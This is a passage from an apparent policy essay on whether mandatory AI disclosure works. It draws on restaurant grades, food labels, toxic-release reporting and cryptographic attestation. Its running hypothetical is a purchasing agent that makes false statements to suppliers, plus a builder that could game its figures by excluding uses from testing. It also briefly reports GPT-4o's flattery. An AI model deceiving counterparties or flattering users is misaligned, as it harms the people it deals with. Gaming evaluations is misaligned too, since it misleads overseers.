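
If the developer chose which researchers to vet and admit, it could exclude its critics. The EU's Digital Services Act offers a model in which researchers who want data from a large platform apply to a national regulator. The regulator checks that they are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure. Researchers must also make their results public free of charge.

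### Where tiering can fail

**Companies may redact too much.** They could cite security to hide embarrassing results, for instance by claiming that publishing an agent's higher failure rate in urgent negotiations would help dishonest suppliers. *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025), a note by the law firm ZwillGen, warns developers that excessive redaction may undermine their disclosures, but a company with something to hide may want that. A statute could list facts that nobody may redact, such as failure rates for ordinary conduct. It could also have redactions expire after a year or two unless the developer justified them again, which would suit flaws that the developer has since fixed.

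**Regulators may leak.** European data protection officials have a duty of secrecy that continues after they leave their jobs. This deters careless or disloyal staff, but not hackers. In 2015 the US government's personnel office disclosed that hackers had stolen records on about 21.5 million people, many from security checks. A regulator that held every developer's unpublished test results would be an attractive target. It could reduce the danger by inspecting the most sensitive material at the developer's premises and keeping only its own conclusions. SB 53's retention rule similarly leaves the full text with the developer.

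**Regulators may not understand what they receive.** The cryptography case was unusually favourable because the NSA employs some of the world's best cryptographers. A state emergency office has no comparable expertise in how AI agents behave, and New York's new AI office hired its first full-time employee only in September. An inexperienced regulator may accept a weak safety argument, or a weak reason for secrecy, because it doesn't know what to ask. Auditors and vetted researchers can help if they are allowed to tell the regulator when they disagree with the developer.

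**The public loses some of its ability to find mistakes.** An outsider with an unusual skill may notice something every official reader has missed, and a journalist may ask a question a regulator would rather avoid. Governments can also have their own interests. The NSA, for example, protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones, so it could benefit from a flaw that stayed secret. There is no sign that this happened in December, when the agency urged operators to replace the affected systems quickly, but the public could judge this only from the agency's actions. Regulators could at least publish a list of the documents they hold and the reasons for withholding each, so that people know what to ask for.

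### Proving a claim without revealing its basis

Some technical methods let outsiders check a claim without seeing the secret behind it. The simplest for an agent is the signed evidence that Chan suggests for system prompts. It could work as follows:

1. The builder publishes a digital fingerprint of its system prompt, as a developer might for its training data.
2. When the agent starts, a secure chip in the server computes the fingerprint of the prompt that has actually been loaded.
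3. The chip signs the result with a secret key that its manufacturer installed.
4. An outsider checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the two fingerprints.

This also works when the prompt is secret. An auditor could read the full text, confirm that it forbids invented offers and publish its fingerprint. Without seeing the prompt, the supplier could then check that the agent was running the one the auditor had read. The evidence would not show that the agent obeys the prompt. It might also miss instructions that reach the model another way, such as through a tool, unless the chip measures those too. Outsiders would have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Chan presents this as a commitment developers could make in future, not as a standard feature of today's agents.

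**Zero-knowledge proofs** can support more complicated claims. One party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In an example from Trail of Bits, a program adds two secret numbers and publishes their sum, 5. The proof shows that the program ran correctly, but a reader can't tell whether the secret numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

Google used such a proof in March 2026 when it announced that future quantum computers could break a common form of encryption with fewer resources than experts had thought. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* explains that the company had consulted the US government and wanted to let others verify the result without giving attackers "a roadmap". Google kept the design of its quantum circuit, a sequence of operations for a quantum computer, secret. A public program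 tested the circuit on 9,024 random inputs, counted the resources it needed and produced the proof.

In April, Trail of Bits forged a proof that appeared to beat Google's. It supposedly showed that a circuit could do the same task without a resource-intensive kind of operation that Google's circuits needed at least two million times. No such circuit exists. The firm had exploited errors in Google's checking software, and Google then corrected them. Google's scientific claims were unaffected. Trail of Bits found the errors only because Google had published the software with clear instructions, which is a good argument for keeping the method of checking open even when the evidence is secret.

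Bischoff reports in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* that the circuit did not stay secret for long. Craig Gidney, one of the Google researchers, has since argued that withholding the solution drew more attention to the problem than ordinary publication would have. Knowing that a solution exists can also remove the hardest part of finding it. Anthropic and OpenAI took a similar risk when they announced that some current encryption has weaknesses. A zero-knowledge proof might have made their claim easier to verify, but it would normally have had to specify which algorithm they had weakened, and they wanted to keep that secret.

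An agent's builder could in principle use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a published grading program had counted six false statements in 1,500 confidential negotiations. Suppliers could check the count without reading other companies' emails. But such proofs take a great deal of computing power, especially if the grader is itself a large AI model. The proof also could not show that the builder had included every negotiation or that the grader had identified false statements correctly, so an auditor would still have to check both.

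## Do disclosure duties change what companies do?

Disclosure duties sometimes change what companies do, but often not in the way lawmakers intended. For a duty to work through its readers, the company must publish true information, and that information must reach someone who can use it and change that person's choice. The company must then respond by behaving better. Suppose the builder of the shop's purchasing agent has to publish that the agent makes false statements in 1.7% of urgent negotiations. Suppliers benefit only if someone sees that figure and does something that makes the builder want to lower it.

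In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) call this chain an action cycle. They studied 18 disclosure policies, 15 American and three international. They distinguish a policy that has effects from one that is effective. If nutrition labels lead shoppers to replace sugary biscuits with fatty ones, the labels have had an effect but have not made anyone healthier. They used other researchers' studies to rate eight of the American policies.

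| Policy | Who used the information | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Company accounts | Investors, analysts and managers | Highly effective |
| Restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles | Diners and restaurant managers | Highly effective |
| Mortgage lending by race and income | Advocacy groups and bank regulators | Highly effective |
| Nutrition labels | Mainly health-conscious, well-educated shoppers | Moderately effective |
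| Factories' toxic releases | Regulators, Congress and the polluters themselves | Moderately effective |
| Chemical hazards at work | Companies that buy chemicals, more than their workers | Moderately effective |
| Deaths after heart surgery | Some hospitals, but few patients | Ineffective |
| Plant closures and mass layoffs | Few workers, because notice came too late | Ineffective |

Later research has undermined part of the evidence on restaurant grades.

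### Do companies publish, and is it true?

Companies can easily ignore a duty when outsiders can't tell who owes it, as happened with New York City's law on hiring tools. Governments have also been reluctant to describe their own use of AI. *Securing meaningful transparency of public sector use of AI*, by the charity Public Law Project, compares the rules for public bodies in Canada, the EU, France, Japan and the United States. Some require detailed public records, but others have vague rules, weak enforcement or records that are hard to find. In Britain, the charity identified more than fifty automated tools in government. Most came to light through slow research, including freedom of information requests.

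The threat of fines seems to encourage disclosure, since many of the EU's training-data summaries appeared only as the date approached when the Commission could start imposing fines. Developers also released more models in that time, so the threat can't explain the whole increase in summaries.

Shen and colleagues think the history of food labels, a popular model for AI disclosure, should be a warning. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested random samples and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The current compulsory labels took effect that year, so some of these errors may have been early mistakes. But the FDA and the Department of Agriculture, which share responsibility for food labels, both stopped random sampling, so shoppers can't easily tell whether accuracy has improved.

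From 1998 to 2008 the FDA obtained only two court injunctions against misleading labels, in a market with hundreds of thousands of claims. It has other powers, such as removing a wrongly labelled product from sale, but in practice companies largely police themselves. Consumers cannot sue under federal labelling law. Competitors can sue over misleading claims, and in 2014 the Supreme Court allowed POM Wonderful, a pomegranate juice company, to sue Coca-Cola over a juice label. The Federal Trade Commission also pursued POM over POM's own health claims.

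Shen and colleagues call the difference between what the law requires companies to disclose and what anyone makes sure they disclose accurately the "enforcement gap". They expect it to be wider for AI than for food. Food agencies employ many scientists but still can't check most labels, and few government agencies have any AI experts. A laboratory can measure the vitamin A in a cereal, and the recipe rarely changes. But to check the builder's 1.7% figure, an inspector would have to run hundreds of urgent negotiations, and the agent might change the following week.

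They recommend narrowing the gap by putting one agency in charge, funding it well enough to act, and setting penalties in proportion to the violation. Competitors could also help to police claims about agents, since a rival builder can buy the purchasing agent and test it.

### Who can use the information?

Even an accurate disclosure may change nothing, which Shen and colleagues call the "impact gap". Readers may not understand the information, or may have no better product to choose. Their choices may also fail to push the company to act as lawmakers intended.

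Federal home loans in the United States involve 50 disclosure forms, far too many for most borrowers to absorb. Fung and colleagues found that people use information when they value it, can understand it and come across it while they are already making a decision. A hygiene grade in a restaurant's window meets all three conditions. The shop might pay attention to the agent's failure rate if it appeared on the screen where the builder asks for access to the shop's bank account. The shop is much less likely to look for that figure in a long document on the builder's website.

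The closest parallel to agents may be the safety sheets that US employers have had to provide for hazardous chemicals since 1983. Workers understood only about 60% of the information on them, and in one analysis only 51% of the sheets were at least partly accurate in every section. But the sheets became useful to companies that buy chemicals. In a 1992 government survey, 30% of employers said they had switched to less hazardous substances because of the information they received. Employers may have exaggerated, but a company choosing a chemical has the expertise and freedom to pick another. An agent builder choosing a model is in a similar position if a safer model is available.

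Readers of disclosures can also act on behalf of people who would never see them. US banks must report their mortgage lending by race, sex and income. A Federal Reserve study used this data to compare applicants with similar finances, and found that the rejection rate was 7 to 8 percentage points higher for minority applicants than for white ones. Advocacy groups used the figures to negotiate with individual banks, which had reason to listen because regulators considered their lending records when deciding whether to approve a merger. Researchers could help suppliers in the same way by comparing how often different agents deceive them, but they would need a regulator or a large customer with some power over the agents' builders.

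Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, argue that insurers, auditors, investors and purchasing departments could also use standardised AI disclosures to reward safer products. They cite commercial property owners who fitted new roofs to keep their insurance premiums down. An insurer covering the builder against claims from suppliers could similarly charge more for an agent with a high failure rate.

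This is an argument from analogy, and Tomei and colleagues point out some difficulties. Many products depend on the same few models, so one fault could lead to claims from thousands of customers at once. The law on who is liable is also unsettled. Doubts about cyber insurance raised at the 2025 workshop on law-following AI suggest that insurers don't always manage to change their customers' behaviour.

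### Do readers choose differently?

Nutrition labels changed some people's shopping. Well-educated shoppers and those interested in health responded most, while older and poorer shoppers changed little. The labels did not cover restaurant meals or fast food, which together with delicatessen food made up about half of household spending on food. Americans ate less fat in the early 1990s but no fewer calories, and their fat consumption later rose markedly. One study found a slight improvement in diets, and another linked the labels to lower body weight among white women. The overall effect on health was unclear when Fung and colleagues reviewed the research.

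People who have no real alternative can't choose differently, however clear the information is. US employers must give sixty days' notice of large layoffs, but by then the company has usually made its decision and the workers are still too busy to look properly for new jobs. The shop could change builders, but would probably end up with a model from one of the same three developers. Its supplier can't choose the agent at all. The supplier could at most use the 1.7% figure to ask for proof of the rival offer, which would still be worth doing.

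The company must also understand why its customers are leaving. The Transparency Policy Project, which Fung, Graham and Weil set up at Harvard, points out that managers need to understand readers' reactions and have a reason to care about them. A builder that loses a customer may blame its price and never learn that the customer left because of the failure rate.

### Better conduct, or only better figures?

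In January 1998 Los Angeles County introduced cards that show a restaurant's hygiene grade at its entrance. The economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found that revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and by 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C, according to the Transparency Policy Project. The share of restaurants with an A rose from 58% to 83% by 2003, although more generous grading by inspectors could explain some of that rise. Jin and Leslie also reported that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%. In a second study, Simon, Leslie and colleagues put the fall at 13.1%.

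Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) showed in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* that the finding about illness does not hold up. They had believed the finding when they began planning a trial of restaurant grades in Seattle. But hospital admissions for foodborne illness vary so much by chance that they would have struggled to detect even a 20% fall there, so they re-examined the Los Angeles evidence.

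Ho and colleagues extended the hospital records from five years to 26 and found that a large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the grades began. Admissions in Los Angeles had peaked around 1994 and were already falling. When they applied the original method to neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading, they found the same "effect".

The original model also wrongly assumed that, outside Los Angeles, foodborne illness followed the same trend as the other digestive illnesses used as a comparison. Foodborne illness was falling while the others were rising. With the rest of Southern California as the comparison, the original model showed a fall of about 24%. When Ho and colleagues allowed the two trends to differ, the estimate became a rise of about 2%, too small to distinguish from zero. The second study had the same faults.

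Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on revenue and inspection scores, so there is still evidence that diners responded and restaurants earned better grades, but no good evidence that fewer people fell ill. Nearly thirty places around the world had adopted restaurant grades by then, and officials or commentators had cited the illness finding in 61% of the debates Ho and colleagues identified. A builder could similarly improve its agent's score in simulated negotiations while the agent deceived as many real suppliers as before. A regulator would have to look at complaints and actual transactions to find out whether deception had fallen.

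Reported pollution also fell after the United States made factories disclose it. Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986, after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people. Manufacturers had to report how much of each listed chemical every factory released. Executives at some large companies soon promised cuts of up to 90%, and reported releases fell by nearly half in just over a decade.

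Ordinary readers had little to do with this, because most house buyers, job seekers and shoppers ignored the figures. The effect on house prices was very small, and share prices fell only briefly when the first figures came out. Executives seem to have acted to protect their companies' reputations and because they expected stricter regulation, which followed. Some may also have been surprised by their companies' totals. A builder that has never counted its agent's false statements could likewise learn a lot from having to do so, even if no customer reads the result.

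It is hard to say how much the Inventory reduced pollution. Companies estimated their own releases and could change the method without notice, so some reported reductions were not real. Replacement chemicals were not always safer. Companies reported releases in pounds, which doesn't show how poisonous each chemical was, much as a single adherence figure doesn't show how serious each violation is. The figures also came out late, with those for 2004 published in April 2006. An agent builder might release several new versions in that time.

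### When disclosure backfires

In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery. A surgeon can improve these figures by operating better or by turning away the sickest patients. The states adjusted the rates for how ill patients were, but many doctors did not trust the adjustment. In a Pennsylvania survey, more than half of heart surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients. A 2003 study by Dranove and colleagues, which Ho and colleagues cite, concluded that publishing the rates made society worse off because hospitals selected their patients.

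Other studies found that New York's adjusted death rate fell substantially in the first three years and that hospitals with very poor ratings improved. Neither patients nor insurers seem to have used the ratings much, so these improvements did not come from patients going elsewhere.

An agent's builder could also improve its figures by choosing which uses to test. It might declare urgent purchases an "unsupported use", leave them out of its tests and report a failure rate below 0.1%, while shops kept using the agent for them. The builder should therefore have to publish what it excluded as well as what it tested.

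A US law requiring companies to declare sesame as an allergen had a different unintended effect. More products listed sesame as an ingredient, which left people with the allergy fewer foods to choose from. Shen and colleagues explain that companies are less likely to be penalized for reporting too much than for reporting too little. AI developers have the same incentive to write that their data "may include" almost anything.

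### Is mandated disclosure a failure in general?

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider called mandatory disclosure a "spectacular failure" in 2011. They argue that most people neither understand nor want the large volume of information these laws produce. Lawmakers keep adding disclosure requirements because disclosure looks cheap and provokes less opposition than a rule about conduct. Ben-Shahar and Schneider once cited the Los Angeles restaurant hygiene grades as a successful simplification, but by 2014 they doubted the reported fall in illness.

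Fung and colleagues agree that many disclosure policies fail, but they think good design can prevent this. So the disagreement is partly about whether the successful policies are exceptions or examples lawmakers can copy. The challenge by Ho and colleagues strengthens the sceptics' position, because the Los Angeles study was central to the case for simple public grades. It does not affect the evidence on mortgage lending or company accounts, where most readers are professionals or organised groups.

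For agents, the sceptics are probably right about the general public. A supplier who receives an email from an agent will not read its system card first. Their argument is weaker for the most likely readers, such as purchasing departments, researchers, insurers and journalists, who are paid to read such documents. But experts miss things too. Enron hid huge losses until it collapsed in 2001, even though analysts and investors had the oldest and most trusted disclosure system in the United States. Journalists also tend to lose interest once the figures are no longer new.

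A bigger problem is that these readers may not want what the supplier wants. The shop benefits when its agent bluffs a supplier into cutting a price, so it might see a high rate of false statements as an advantage. Disclosure to customers works best for faults that hurt customers, such as overspending. To protect suppliers, the published figure would have to expose the builder or the shop to legal claims, higher insurance premiums or action by a regulator.

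### What has happened with AI so far?

The direct evidence is thin and consists mostly of single cases. There is little sign yet that customers have changed what they buy because of a safety framework, a model spec or a data summary. IBM's advertising suggests only that the company expects some businesses to care about training data.

Published information has had clearer effects in legal disputes, where it reached people who could use it. For example, authors suing Meta used the company's own description of its training data against it. But such lawsuits also give developers a reason to publish less. Mandatory disclosure makes it harder for them to publish nothing, though they can still be vague.

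Safety frameworks have given critics written commitments to hold companies to. The Midas Project, for example, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. OpenAI rejected the accusation, so the episode shows that outsiders read these documents, but not that their scrutiny changes what companies do.

Some developers have corrected their models after outside criticism, but it is hard to attribute those corrections to published disclosures. Apollo Research warned Anthropic about Claude Opus 4 before Anthropic published anything, and users noticed GPT-4o's flattery for themselves. In both cases, people found the problem by testing or using the model, and a document alone would probably not have been enough.

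The clearest effect of disclosure so far has been that companies disclose more. After seeing their draft scores in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, companies clarified or published more information. This helps researchers, but it doesn't show that any model became safer.

### Compliance costs

Much of the work a disclosure duty requires is the same for a small company as for a large one. Suppose the purchasing agent's builder must repeat its 1,500 simulated negotiations before each new version, and a person needs five minutes to check each transcript. The checking would take 125 hours. If the builder releases a version every month, one of its thirty employees would spend most of their time on this. Checking only 300 transcripts would take 25 hours but give a less precise figure. Either workload would be a tiny share of staff time at a developer with thousands of employees.

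Heavy disclosure duties on agent builders might favour the largest companies, as some financial rules have. Fung and colleagues cite a 2004 study of US regulators extending reporting duties to companies on a lightly regulated share market. Smaller companies chose not to comply and ended up on a market with even fewer rules. Another study found that after a rule against giving information only to selected investors, small companies lost 17% of the analysts who followed them, while big companies gained 7%. Raising money also became more expensive for the small companies. Shen and colleagues warn against burdening small companies without getting real change from large ones.

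Disclosure duties also cost public agencies money and take up staff time. New York City set aside $3.2 million to introduce restaurant grades, increasing its food safety budget by about 19%. In earlier research, Ho found that the city's inspectors were so inconsistent with one another that the grades were unreliable, and that grading distorted how the city used its enforcement resources. Similarly, an AI regulator that spends time checking whether companies have completed a form has less time to investigate dangerous agents.

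Disclosure may also replace rules about conduct, as it did when New York amended its RAISE Act. But without that change New York might have had no law at all, since California's governor had vetoed a stricter bill. Published figures can also lead to stricter rules later. Members of Congress and regulators who had wanted tighter controls on toxic chemicals for a decade used the first results from the Toxics Release Inventory to argue for those controls.

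Disclosure duties can also weaken over time. In 2006 the Bush administration proposed exempting nearly 4,000 companies from detailed reporting of toxic releases, and suggested that the rest report only every other year to cut costs. Fung and colleagues found that disclosure systems were more likely to weaken than to improve. The systems that improved had well-organised users, published understandable information and benefited at least some of the disclosing companies. Large corporate buyers of agents could organise to defend a disclosure duty, and builders with low failure rates would have a commercial reason to support it. Small suppliers are much less likely to have anyone lobbying for them.
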